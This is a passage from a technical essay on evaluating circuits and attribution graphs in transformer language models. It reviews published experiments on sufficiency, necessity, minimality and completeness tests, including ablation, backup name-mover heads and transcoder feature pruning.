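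In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) used the same approach on ambiguous incomplete sentences. If a comma follows "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is the object of "signed", but if "was" follows, the bill is the subject of a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" has a similar ambiguity. The metric is the logit difference between the two continuations. They set features outside the circuit to zero but left intact the embeddings and first layer of Pythia-70M and the first three layers of Gemma-2-2B.

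| Model | Sentence type | Features in circuit | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "After the politician signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70M | "The guitarist knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "After the politician signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "The guitarist knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

Hanna and Mueller think the score of 3.48 probably means that the circuit lacks many important features that favour one of the two readings. As they lowered the threshold to include more features, the score moved towards 1, with some reversals. It took many hundreds of features to get close to 1 in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma. The formula may also have raised the score, because it averages ratios, and a few small denominators can inflate the average.

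A circuit that scores only 0.20 can contain features that matter a great deal, even though it leaves out most of what is needed to reproduce the model's behavior. When Hanna and Mueller switched the features for subjects, objects and clause boundaries on or off, Pythia's preferred reading reversed, while doing the same to random features changed nothing.

There is little reason to leave the early layers intact when testing an attribution graph for a single prompt. Marks and colleagues had to leave them intact because their test sentences had new words. Hanna and Mueller had no separate test set, but many of the early features missing from their circuits detected words that appear in only one sentence, so their average effects were small. Neither problem arises with a single prompt, because the graph is built and tested on the same tokens. Leaving the early layers intact would just restore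 features that pruning had removed.

### Which model runs the test

An experimenter can run the pruned graph in the replacement model, the local replacement model or the original model. Running it in the replacement model without error terms is the strictest test of whether the interpretable parts can produce the output on their own. Ameisen and colleagues describe matching the original model's output this way as a "hard" evaluation, because one error anywhere along the way can badly degrade the result. Even without pruning, their best replacement model matched the original's top token on only half of the test prompts. A pruned graph's low score could therefore come from the transcoder or from the pruning, and the experimenter needs the unpruned replacement model's score to tell which. The pruned graph's output should still be compared with the original model's, because a graph compared with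 the replacement model could score 1 on a prompt where both gave the wrong token.

In the local replacement model, the unpruned graph reproduces the original output exactly, so any shortfall comes from pruning. However, the errors, attention patterns and denominators are all constants taken from the run that the test is meant to explain. Mazur and colleagues make the more basic objection that an ablation in this model is consistent with the graph by definition, because the graph was extracted from that model, and that it cannot show whether the graph describes the original model. They instead ablate features in the original image generator, subtracting a feature's contribution from the MLP output at one position and letting everything after it respond. They ablate one feature at a time and use unpruned graphs, so the experiment tests predicted effects between features, not sufficiency.

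Their objection is sound for the question they ask, but a pruned graph can still fail in the local replacement model. The invented graph above scored 1.5 or 2.25 there because the pruning rule ignores signs. Features also have activation thresholds, so removing many inputs at once can switch off a kept feature. Running the graph in the local replacement model is therefore a reasonable first test of the pruning. If the graph fails, its nodes were poorly selected even for the model the graph describes. If it passes, it still has to be compared with the original model.

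The local replacement model and the original model are likely to respond differently when the pruned nodes are ablated. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way, the responses one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew in later layers, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction. Default pruning removes about nine nodes in ten. Ablating all of these together is probably a much larger disturbance than changing a few features, so the two models' responses should differ more.

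Running the test in the original model also has problems. Subtracting the pruned features' contributions from an MLP's output leaves the kept features' contributions plus the transcoder's error, which is the part of the output that no feature represents. This error isn't constant in the original model, because the next MLP computes its full output from the altered stream, so computation outside the graph continues. The experimenter can remove the error by substituting the transcoder's output for the MLP's, but doing this in every layer turns the original model into the replacement model.

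Cross-layer transcoders complicate this test because one feature contributes to the MLP outputs of several layers. Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers, change the feature's contribution to each MLP output in that range, and start recomputing from the end of it. Within the range, MLP outputs don't respond to changes made in earlier layers. This works for testing one feature or a small group, but the pruned features of a whole graph are spread over nearly all layers. If the range covered them all, almost no MLP outputs would respond to the pruning, and the test would come close to adding up recorded contributions, much like the last row of the table above. A whole-graph test would need something like the iterative version of the intervention, which their paper also describes.

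### Transcoder features tested in the replacement model

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, ran one of the two experiments that come closest to a sufficiency test of an attribution graph. Their method keeps between 50 and 800 cross-layer transcoder features for each two-names prompt. On average, about 4,200 features are active per prompt in Llama-3.2-1B and 5,200 in Gemma-2-2B. These counts all include a feature once for every position where it is active. They then ran the replacement model on 2,000 prompts using only the kept features.

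They scored the result by the normalised logit difference, using a fully corrupted baseline as the empty circuit, and by the KL divergence from the original model's next-token distribution. The table gives means and standard deviations for their best selection method. This method ranks features by the gradient-based estimate described earlier, then re-ranks those near the cutoff by how well they combine with features already chosen.

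| Features kept | Llama: score | Llama: KL | Gemma: score | Gemma: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 1.22 ± 0.56 | 0.34 ± 0.40 | 0.82 ± 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.35 ± 0.15 | 1.12 ± 0.52 | 0.40 ± 0.44 | 0.73 ± 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.43 ± 0.16 | 0.85 ± 0.42 | 0.55 ± 0.46 | 0.52 ± 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.58 ± 0.18 | 0.53 ± 0.26 | 0.74 ± 0.51 | 0.30 ± 0.19 |
| 800 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.22 ± 0.13 | 0.90 ± 0.52 | 0.15 ± 0.10 |

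Fifty features are about 1% of those active, so recovering a third of the logit difference with them is respectable, but the circuit is still far from sufficient. Assuming natural logarithms, a KL divergence of 1.22 means that, on a geometric average, the circuit assigns about 3.4 times less probability than the original model does to the tokens the original model expects. With 800 features this factor falls to about 1.25 in Llama, but the circuit then includes almost a fifth of the active features. Chen and colleagues consider circuits of 400 or more features too large for people to understand well. Default pruning of an attribution graph typically keeps about a tenth of the nodes, which would be roughly 400 to 500 on these prompts, so the 400-feature row is the nearest in size.

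The spreads matter more than the means for attribution graphs because each graph covers only one prompt. In Gemma at 800 features, a prompt one standard deviation below the mean scores 0.38, and one above it scores 1.42. A researcher who drew a single graph of this size could get either result. In Gemma, the spread of the KL values across prompts shrinks as the circuit grows, but the spread of the sufficiency score does not. This suggests that part of the variation in the score comes from dividing by small numbers on some prompts.

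The way features are ranked strongly affects small circuits. At 50 features in Llama, a competing gradient-based method scored 0.15, half the best method's score, although the two were nearly equal by 400. Keeping the most strongly active features did worse at every size, with a KL divergence at 200 features of 1.32 in Llama and 1.18 in Gemma. When Chen and colleagues drew active features at random, they needed about 4,000, nearly all of the active features in Llama, to match the KL of the 100 that their basic gradient method chose. Omitting a random few percent of the active features apparently did about as much damage as omitting all but those 100, so a very large circuit can still fail because it lacks a few important features.

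These figures can't be read as scores for default attribution graphs, because default pruning ranks nodes by influence, without a corrupted prompt, and influence could do better or worse than the rankings Chen and colleagues tried. They also don't state how they handled the error terms or whether they froze the attention patterns, and either choice could have raised the scores. For a second task, on Python docstrings, they report only KL. As the number of features rose from 50 to 800, KL fell from 0.74 to 0.14 in Llama and from 0.40 to 0.12 in Gemma, so the slow improvement with size isn't limited to the two-names task.

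### Neurons tested in the original model

Using neurons as nodes avoids two of the difficulties above. Neurons are parts of the original model, so there are no reconstruction errors to place inside or outside the circuit, and an experimenter can ablate neurons without replacing the MLP. Arora and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B on the kinds of subject–verb agreement sentences that Marks and colleagues had used.

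Their best method of choosing neurons first simplifies the model into something that closely resembles a local replacement model. They run the original model on a sentence, then treat its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and part of each MLP's activation function as constants. One backward pass through this simplified model gives the sensitivity of the logit difference to every neuron. Where two quantities are multiplied together, the method halves the gradient to avoid counting the same contribution twice. They multiply each neuron's sensitivity by the difference between its activations on two versions of the sentence, one with a singular subject and one with a plural. They average these scores over 300 training pairs and keep the top neurons.

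The test uses the original model without these simplifications. Arora and colleagues set all neurons outside the circuit to their average activations and measured the normalised logit difference on 40 held-out pairs for each type of sentence. With about 200 neurons in the circuit, the score was close to 1. The attention heads aren't nodes in this test, so they recompute their patterns from the altered residual stream.

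This is the most encouraging result for attribution graphs so far, because it shows that a ranking computed with frozen attention and normalisation can pick out units that suffice in the original model. Arora and colleagues report that their main findings also hold when they rank neurons without a contrasting sentence, which is closer to how attribution graphs work. But their ranking estimates a neuron's signed effect on a chosen logit difference. The influence score used in pruning is computed from unsigned, normalised weights, without a chosen alternative answer, so the result doesn't validate that score.

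The score is near-perfect at 200 neurons, compared with 0.43 and 0.55 at 200 transcoder features, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to conclude that neurons are the better unit.

| | Chen and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Cross-layer transcoder feature | MLP neuron |
| Chosen from | Each prompt separately | 300 sentence pairs together |
| Task | Which of two names comes next | Singular or plural verb |
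| Model in the test | Replacement model, for models of about 1 and 2 billion parameters | Original model, 8 billion parameters |
| Empty circuit | Fully corrupted baseline | All neurons at their averages |

The choice between neurons and features may be one of the less important differences. Arora and colleagues also built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, using the same model, task and ablation, and found that neurons did about as well. The feature circuits could also include error nodes, so the comparison isn't purely between neurons and features, but it gives no sign that features do much worse.

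The task probably matters more. Choosing a verb form depends mostly on whether the subject is singular or plural, whereas choosing the right name requires the model to detect the repeated name and attend to the other one. The baselines also retain different information. An average over agreement sentences keeps what they have in common, such as the expectation of a verb, so the 200 neurons only have to supply the choice between singular and plural. The selection method favours the neurons as well. Wu and Barez got lower scores from circuits chosen on one sentence than from circuits chosen over a whole dataset, and Chen and colleagues chose their circuits one prompt at a time. Finally, any mismatch between the replacement model and the original can lower the features' scores, but neurons don't have this problem. A fair comparison would keep all of these factors the same and change only the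 unit.

Both experiments show that a modest number of units, selected by rules designed for the purpose, can recover part or nearly all of a chosen logit difference. They don't test a graph produced by the default pruning procedure.

### Why Anthropic doesn't test its diagrams

Ameisen and colleagues treat sufficiency as one of three goals for their method, along with interpretability and faithfulness to the original model's mechanisms. They measure it in two ways. The stricter measure is how often the whole replacement model gives the same top token as the original. The softer one is the share of a graph's influence that comes from errors, with pruned nodes also counted as errors. On their acronym-completion prompt, the graph completeness score falls from 0.87 to 0.70 as the node threshold drops from 0.95 to the default of 0.8, and to 0.58 at 0.7. Neither measure involves running the pruned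 graph, since the first runs the unpruned replacement model and the second is calculated from edge weights.

Ameisen and colleagues usually also present a diagram in which a researcher has picked out the most noteworthy parts of a pruned graph and grouped similar features into boxes. They deliberately don't measure the sufficiency of these diagrams, which often leave out parts that are "boring" but necessary. For example, a diagram of how a model adds 36 and 59 may omit the features that represent the prompt being a maths problem. The researchers leave finding a principled way to separate the interesting parts from the rest to future work.

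This is a convincing reason not to run the standard test on a diagram. A diagram without the maths features would almost certainly fail, and the failure wouldn't show whether its account of the addition was right. In Hanna and Mueller's circuits, for example, features control the model's answer even though the circuit as a whole scores badly. The behaviour of small circuits in Chen and colleagues' experiment is also consistent with this argument. On a prompt about Arthur and Ruby, cutting the circuit from 100 features to 50 removed a feature that responds to the "and" joining the two names, a grammatical detail that a person drawing a diagram might well omit.

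But whether a feature is "boring" is the researcher's own judgement. A feature may be missing from a diagram because its role is obvious or because nobody could work out what it does, and without a test the two cases look the same. Hanna and Mueller left some features out of their analysis because they couldn't interpret them. These features seemed to activate at random or on almost all text, but they had some effect on the model's predictions. A diagram of addition that omitted features like these could be missing a real part of the arithmetic.

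A modified test could deal with much of this. An experimenter could give everything outside the diagram its values from another addition problem, such as 41 + 27, instead of setting it to zero. Features that only mark the prompt as a maths problem should be about equally active in both problems, so they would stay in place without being part of the diagram. The test would then show whether the features in the diagram are enough to change the answer from 68 to 95. Ameisen and colleagues similarly propose comparing families of prompts and setting aside the features that all of them share. The experimenter could also list the generic parts explicitly, add them to the diagram and run the two together. If that combination still failed, it would be missing something the diagram's author had not accounted for.

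The omission of dull but necessary parts is also a problem only for the diagrams. The default pruning program selects features by their influence, so it keeps the maths features if they have enough. The omission therefore doesn't prevent a researcher from running the pruned graph itself, with the errors and attention patterns handled in a stated way, and reporting what behaviour survives.

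## Necessity and minimality: what is lost when the circuit is removed

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour on its own even if the full model would perform just as well without it. To test whether the circuit is necessary, an experimenter ablates it, leaves the rest of the model running and measures what is lost. "Necessary" can mean that the behaviour fails without the circuit as a whole, or that it degrades whenever any single part is missing. Minimality is the weaker claim that each part makes a difference once some other set of parts has been removed.

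### Removing the whole circuit

For a circuit C in a model M, the complement score is the share of the metric that remains when the circuit is ablated:

(m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M∖C is the model with only the circuit ablated, and ∅ is again the model with every component ablated. A score near 0 means the model has lost the behaviour. For example, when Chen, Jin and colleagues removed one of their trained subgraphs, GPT-2 did no better than chance at the two-names task.

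Large circuits pass this test too easily, since damaging enough of a model will destroy any behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that removing even a small random set of transcoder features can do serious damage, so a complement score is informative only when compared with the scores for random sets of the same size.

Gao and Gao ran this control on what they call readers, the heads in Qwen3-4B that copy the labels of matching examples. Ablating twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. The intact margin must have been about 0.7, because ablating the brake heads raised it by 1.39, nearly tripling it. Ablating the twenty readers therefore removed roughly the whole margin. But no single reader was necessary, since ablating any one of them lowered the margin by at most 0.09.

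### Wang and colleagues' minimality score

Requiring every part to be necessary on its own would rule out some correct circuits. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that runs two identical subcircuits in parallel and succeeds if either one does. Removing a node from one subcircuit changes nothing, because the other still works. But if the experimenter first removes one subcircuit, every node in the other becomes essential.

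Their minimality score builds in this preliminary removal. For a node v in the circuit C, the researcher picks a set K of other nodes in the circuit and computes

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

where F is the average logit difference. The node passes if at least one choice of K gives a high score. All 26 heads in the two-names circuit scored at least 1% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The table gives five of them.

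| Role of the head tested | Removed beforehand | Before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the repeated name | The two other such heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| Steers attention away from the repeated name | The three other such heads | 0.43 | 0.24 | 5% |
| Lowers the logits of names | The one other such head | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| Copies the remaining name | The two other main copying heads | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
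| Copies names as a backup | The name-copying heads and those that lower names | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

In two of these rows, removing the head improved the circuit's performance on the task. The score is an absolute value, so it counts improvement and damage alike. That is reasonable for a head whose role is to lower the logits of names, but odder for the copying head in the fourth row, which passes the minimality test because removing it helped.

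The test is also fairly easy to pass. Wang and colleagues picked K separately for each head, and a researcher who tries enough sets will probably find one where the head matters a little. They scored only heads already in the circuit, so the 1% can't be compared with the score of an irrelevant head. And because the score compares two versions of the circuit, it doesn't show that the head matters in the full model, where other components may perform the same function.

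### Removing the name movers

The best-known failure of a simple necessity test comes from the same circuit. Three of the late heads that path patching had identified are name movers, which copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three together, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They repeated path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads had taken over. They chose the eight heads with the largest effects among those not already in the circuit and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like the originals. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the repeated name, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

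The backups are only part of the compensation. The two heads that normally lower the logits of names also lowered them less, and one began to help. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this.

The 5% drop correctly measures how much worse GPT-2 does without its name movers, but it is a poor estimate of how much they contribute in the intact model. To estimate that, the experimenter has to stop the other heads from responding to the removal, as path patching does by holding them at their recorded outputs.

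The local replacement model used to build an attribution graph freezes attention patterns, so a backup mechanism that works by attending to different positions can't respond to an ablation. The same ablation could therefore do a lot of damage in the replacement model and very little in the original model.

### Mueller's argument about missed causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that cases like the name movers follow from the idea of causation behind ablation tests. The argument runs roughly as follows:

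1. Ablation methods treat a component as a cause of a behaviour if the behaviour changes when the component does.
2. When two causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing either one leaves the effect in place.
3. Neural networks contain a great deal of redundancy. Researchers can often prune them, or train smaller networks to imitate them, with little loss of performance.
4. Researchers mostly ablate components one at a time, because the number of possible combinations is far too large to test.
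5. They therefore miss some causes systematically, and they don't know how many or of what kind.

A standard example from philosophy illustrates the second step. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so a test that removes one rock at a time identifies neither as a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, they call it preemption.

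Backup heads are an example of preemption, which researchers can uncover by ablating the components they have already found and searching again. They can't start this way with overdetermination, because ablating one cause at a time reveals neither.

Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter, even when there are many to search, because the omissions may not be random. If a model stores some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation studies will repeatedly miss the same kinds.

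Another reply is that the rock analogy is misleading because effects in a network come in degrees. Two neurons that push in the same direction each contribute something, so removing one should have a measurable effect. Mueller answers that this effect can be tiny if the component they feed is already near its maximum. Researchers also usually keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold, so they treat small effects as if they were zero.

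This second reply seems stronger to me, and Mueller concedes much of it. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and several causes of one effect usually add up instead of duplicating one another. Pruning shows that a network has spare capacity, but the argument requires components that are all active on the same input and are each sufficient for the effect.

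Gao and Gao's readers look more like the additive case. No head writes more than 0.2 of the margin directly, so a large margin has to be a sum over many heads. Ablating seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 on one kind of label and 0.50 on the other, which would not be expected if the readers were redundant. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four recovered about half of the first loss and very little of the second, so the ablated heads had apparently carried information that the others lacked. Ablating heads one at a time would still miss most of these readers if the threshold were 0.1, so Mueller's practical warning holds even when the causes are additive.

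Mueller suggests searching greedily over sets of components, using more varied data, and injecting high activations as well as removing them. Under the last proposal, a component would count as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour or if switching it on produces the behaviour. This would count both rocks as causes. But it would also count a component that was inactive on the prompt but could have produced the behaviour, so the test mixes evidence of necessity with evidence of sufficiency.

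Mueller also points out that dependence does not always carry through a chain of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, ablating a feature can weaken the next feature in a graph without changing the output.

Requiring every node to affect the output can therefore remove the early steps of an explanation. Mueller examined a circuit from Marks and colleagues in which Pythia-70M continues a numbered list, and which contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing feeding into it. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the metric and found a chain leading to it, from features for particular numbers, to features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing ones. Each edge of an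 attribution graph similarly measures one node's direct effect on another, so the graph can include such steps. They may then fail a necessity test on the final output.

### Removing a cross-layer feature

A cross-layer transcoder feature is harder to ablate than an attention head. The head's output enters the residual stream in one place, whereas the feature contributes to the MLP outputs of several layers and corresponds to no single component of the original model.

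Suppose a feature adds 3 units in some direction to the MLP output at layer 5 and 2 units at layer 6. Suppose also that the real MLP at layer 6 produces its 2 units because it reads the 3 from layer 5. If we subtract the 3 units and let the model continue, layer 6 stops producing its 2 units. If we also subtract the feature's contribution at layer 6, we remove the same 2 units twice, and the output there falls to −2.

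Constrained patching, the fixed-range intervention that Ameisen and colleagues use, avoids this double counting because MLP outputs within the range don't respond to the ablation. If the range is layers 5 to 6, the experimenter subtracts 3 and then 2, and both contributions end at zero.

The choice of range affects what the experiment can show. If the range covers layer 6, the experimenter imposes the loss of the 2 units, and the result depends on the transcoder correctly attributing them to this feature. If the range stops at layer 5, the real layer 6 is recomputed from the changed input. Its 2 units will disappear if they depended on the feature, and stay if they came from something else that happened to be active at the same time. A short range is therefore a better test of the original model's mechanism, but is less certain to remove everything attributed to the feature. A necessity result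 should be reported with its range, and should ideally hold for several ranges.

When Ameisen and colleagues disturb a feature, they check whether other features and the output change in ways consistent with the graph. They report that the results generally agree qualitatively, with some deviations. They don't require the output to collapse, so a feature can meet this standard if disturbing it weakens the next feature, even if the model still gives the same answer.

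### Most single-feature ablations change nothing

Chen and colleagues tested features one at a time on the two-names task, which took more than 4,000 runs of the model per prompt. On average, only 255 features per prompt had any effect in Llama-3.2-1B and 185 in Gemma-2-2B, or 6% and 4% of those active. They attribute the other features' lack of effect to redundancy among the features and to compensation when one is removed.

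I doubt that redundancy explains all of the zero effects, because removing a redundant feature should usually have a small effect rather than none. The method appears to replace each feature's value with its value on a corrupted prompt, so a feature that is equally active on both prompts can't have an effect. This would be true of many features for grammar or for the word "store". Some of the zeros may therefore come from features that aren't specific to these names, rather than from redundant ones.

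Chen and colleagues also used the single-feature effects to choose circuits, and the result is more informative than the count. The table compares this method with their best gradient-based one by KL divergence from the original model's output, where lower is better.

| Features kept | Llama: single ablations | Llama: gradients | Gemma: single ablations | Gemma: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
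| 200 | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 800 | 1.13 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

The two methods perform about equally well for the top 50 features. Beyond roughly 200, single ablations no longer distinguish one feature from another, so the choice becomes close to random. The gradient method finds several hundred more features that together remove most of the remaining error. Many of these must have had little or no effect when ablated alone, so a researcher who deleted every individually unnecessary feature would lose much of what the model depends on.

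Testing features in pairs can reveal some of their interactions. Chen and colleagues define the synergy of two features as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. In Llama, a feature for words beginning with J had a synergy of +0.16 with a feature for given names, so their joint effect was larger than that sum. Its synergy with a feature for the name "Jacob" was −0.38, which suggests that the two provide overlapping evidence. Either feature in an overlapping pair can look dispensable until the other is removed, and the minimality score is meant to detect this.

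### Pushing a feature below zero

When removing a feature has little effect, an experimenter can subtract more than its full contribution. Subtracting the contribution once sets it to zero, while subtracting it five times leaves −4 times the original, which the feature never produces by itself because its activation can't be negative.

Subtracting a feature's contribution more than once can make an unnecessary feature appear necessary. Suppose the correct token leads its rival by 2 logits and a feature supplies 0.5 of that lead. Removing the feature leaves a lead of 1.5, so the answer stays the same. If effects add, subtracting the contribution five times puts the correct token behind by 0.5, and the answer changes. Any feature that favours the correct token would then change the answer if its contribution were subtracted enough times.

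Inhibiting a feature past zero can be reasonable, because a transcoder feature may capture only part of the signal it stands for, with the rest in the error or in similar features. If it captures half, subtracting it twice removes roughly the right amount. But the experimenter seldom knows the fraction, and a strength chosen because it produced an effect can't also be evidence that the effect exists. Strong inhibition shows that the model responds to a direction. The result at strength 1 is the relevant one for necessity, and any stronger setting needs a control of the same size. Gao and Gao use a similar control when they add a direction to the residual stream. They start from the amount by which the model's own activity differs between two matched prompts, and compare the result with that of adding a random direction of equal length.

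### Labelled groups against random groups

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, provide a control for groups of features. Their program sorts the features in Gemma-2-2B's attribution graphs into labelled groups, such as "Texas" or "Say (Austin)", based on how each feature responds to a few related prompts. They test the labels by trying to change the model's answer to a different one. For example, on a prompt about the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, they inhibit the groups for Indiana and Indianapolis, amplify those for Minnesota and Saint Paul, and check whether the model answers "Saint Paul".

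Each swap has a random counterpart with the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside all the labelled groups for that domain. The table gives results at the default strengths, −2 for inhibition and 20 for amplification.

| Domain | Original answer gone: labelled | Original answer gone: random | New answer appears: labelled | New answer appears: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
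| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters' first names | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

In three of the four domains, intervening on random features removed the original answer more often than intervening on the labelled ones. For books, the rates were 88% for random features and 64% for labelled ones, which shows that an intervention this large will usually destroy the answer whichever features it touches. Without the random comparison, the 64% could have been taken as decent evidence that the model needed the labelled features.

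Birardi and Paulo conclude that suppressing an answer is easy because inhibition works regardless of what a feature represents. Their design doesn't quite establish this, because every run also amplifies other features twentyfold, and that alone might suppress the original answer. They say inhibition at −2 drives a feature's contribution to near zero, but if they add −2 times the contribution to a stream that already contains it once, −1 times the contribution remains. A cleaner necessity test would set the labelled features to zero, amplify nothing and repeat the procedure on the random sets.

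The labels do much better at producing the new answer. When Birardi and Paulo tried different combinations of groups and tuned the amplification, the success rate rose to 73% for state capitals, 78% for books, 42% for founders and 19% for painters. Random sets reached between 0% and 8%, with the strength also tuned and the best of three draws counted. For state capitals, the tuned random rate (0.7%) is below the untuned one (4.6%), so the two were probably not scored in the same way. These results are good evidence that the amplified groups carry information about specific answers. They are closer to a sufficiency result, and give little evidence about whether the model needed the inhibited groups.

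A failure in a swap from *Girl with a Pearl Earring* to *Guernica* bears more directly on necessity. Birardi and Paulo inhibited 88 features for the original painter and amplified 195 for the new one, but the model still gave "Johannes", Vermeer's first name, a probability of about 50% two tokens later. Either the labelled groups left out features that also carry the name, or the model had another way to produce it.

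### Whether every part has to be necessary

Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the acronym "DAG" shows why a strict rule would be too narrow. It has separate groups of features for saying D, A and G in the right positions. All three feed a "say DAG" group, and each also has its own edge to the output. If we remove the group for A, the other two still favour "DAG", and few other tokens fit them equally well. The model might give the same answer, but this wouldn't show that the A group had contributed nothing. The readers in Gao and Gao's work raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Gao and Gao report whole populations of heads instead of a minimal set, and they acknowledge that they haven't run Wang and colleagues' conditional test.

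The opposing argument is that if removing a node never has an effect, the node has not been shown to be used. Large edge weights don't show that it is used, because they come from a run with nothing removed. If we could always explain a missing effect by saying that the node works in parallel with something else, no ablation result could count against it.

Minimality is a fair compromise if the researcher identifies the parallel part and removes it first. For the acronym, this means ablating the groups for D and G, then checking whether ablating the A group lowers the probability of "DAG" more than ablating random features from the same layers. A clear drop after removing even one set would support the claim that the A group contributes. A null result is harder to interpret, because the right set to remove first may be one that nobody has tried. At the default threshold, the pruned acronym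 graph has 55 nodes, which leaves 2⁵⁴ possible sets, or about 18 quadrillion, for each node under test. That is too many to search, so the test can't show that a node doesn't matter.

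## Completeness: whether the circuit leaves out anything the model uses

Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model in which an OR operation joins two identical subcircuits, so either one is sufficient. An explanation that mentions only one leaves out half of the computation, but a sufficiency test won't detect the omission. To find such omissions, Wang and colleagues disable the same parts of the circuit and the full model, then check whether the two still behave alike.

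### The incompleteness score

They choose a set K of nodes from the circuit C, ablate it in both the circuit and the model, and compute the incompleteness score:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

F is again the average logit difference. C∖K is the model with K and everything outside the circuit ablated, and M∖K is the model with only K ablated. The circuit is complete if the incompleteness score is small for every K. In the OR example, let C be one of the subcircuits and let K be all of C. C∖K then has nothing left of the circuit and its logit difference is about zero, while M∖K still succeeds through the other subcircuit, so the incompleteness score is about as large as the full model's logit difference.

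Checking every K is infeasible. The two-names circuit has 26 heads, so there are 2²⁶ (about 67 million) subsets, and each requires two averages over a dataset of sentences. Researchers can only search for a subset that exposes a gap, and if they find none, they may have missed one.

Wang and colleagues searched in three ways. They drew ten sets at random, they removed each class of heads in turn (such as the name movers), and they built sets greedily, adding one head at a time to widen the gap. The random sets and the classes all gave small scores. The greedy search found a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference of 3.56. (The circuit's sufficiency score is also 87%, but this is a coincidence.)

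The greedy sets that Wang and colleagues list contain four to seven heads each, drawn from different classes. They couldn't interpret these sets, so they know that the circuit is incomplete but not what it lacks. The true worst-case gap between circuit and model may also be larger than 3.09. Their printed pseudocode picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, which isn't necessarily the head that most widens the gap. If they ran the pseudocode as printed, a search that maximizes the gap directly might find a larger one.

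The small incompleteness scores on random sets are weaker evidence of completeness than they look. The score is low whenever the circuit and the model perform similarly after the same heads are removed, even if both fail. A random subset of the circuit's 26 heads contains 13 on average, and removing that many could make both fail.

### The naive circuit

For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit of 13 heads. It leaves out the eight backup name movers, the two heads that lower the logits of names, and three others. The naive circuit does better on the sufficiency test, with a gap to the full model of 0.1, while the larger circuit has a gap of 0.46.

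The naive circuit fails the completeness test more easily than the larger circuit. When random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, the model did much better than the naive circuit, which lacks the backup heads that take over in the model when the name movers are removed. But when a greedy search chose the heads to remove, the two circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

Removing whole classes of heads isn't an independent check on the larger circuit. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing the name movers, so removing the name movers again tested a gap they had already filled. The greedy search was more likely to find unanticipated gaps, and the 13 extra heads made little difference in that test.

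### The complement score

Because a small sample of sets K can be unreliable, some researchers test completeness with the complement score, which takes less compute. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, removing it should eliminate all of the behaviour. The same score tests whether the circuit as a whole is necessary, so a paper that reports "completeness" may be reporting necessity.

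The complement score and the incompleteness score can disagree. Suppose a model needs step X and then either A or B, and its logit difference is 4 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails.

| Proposed circuit | Circuit alone | Model without the circuit | Largest incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| X, A and B | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit made of X and A does the task alone, and the model fails without it because nothing else can do X. The circuit passes both of these tests even though it omits B. The omission appears only when the experimenter ablates A by itself, which takes the circuit to 0 but leaves the model at 4. A good complement score is therefore weak evidence of completeness if the circuit includes a step that every route shares. The naive two-names circuit may well be an example, since it includes heads that detect the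 repeated name, and the backup name movers also need that information.

Sufficiency and the complement score are the two extreme cases of the incompleteness score. If K is empty, the score is |F(C) − F(M)|, the sufficiency gap. If K is the whole circuit, it is |F(∅) − F(M∖C)|, the size of the complement score before normalisation. A complete circuit must therefore be sufficient and necessary as a whole, but a circuit can be both and still be incomplete.

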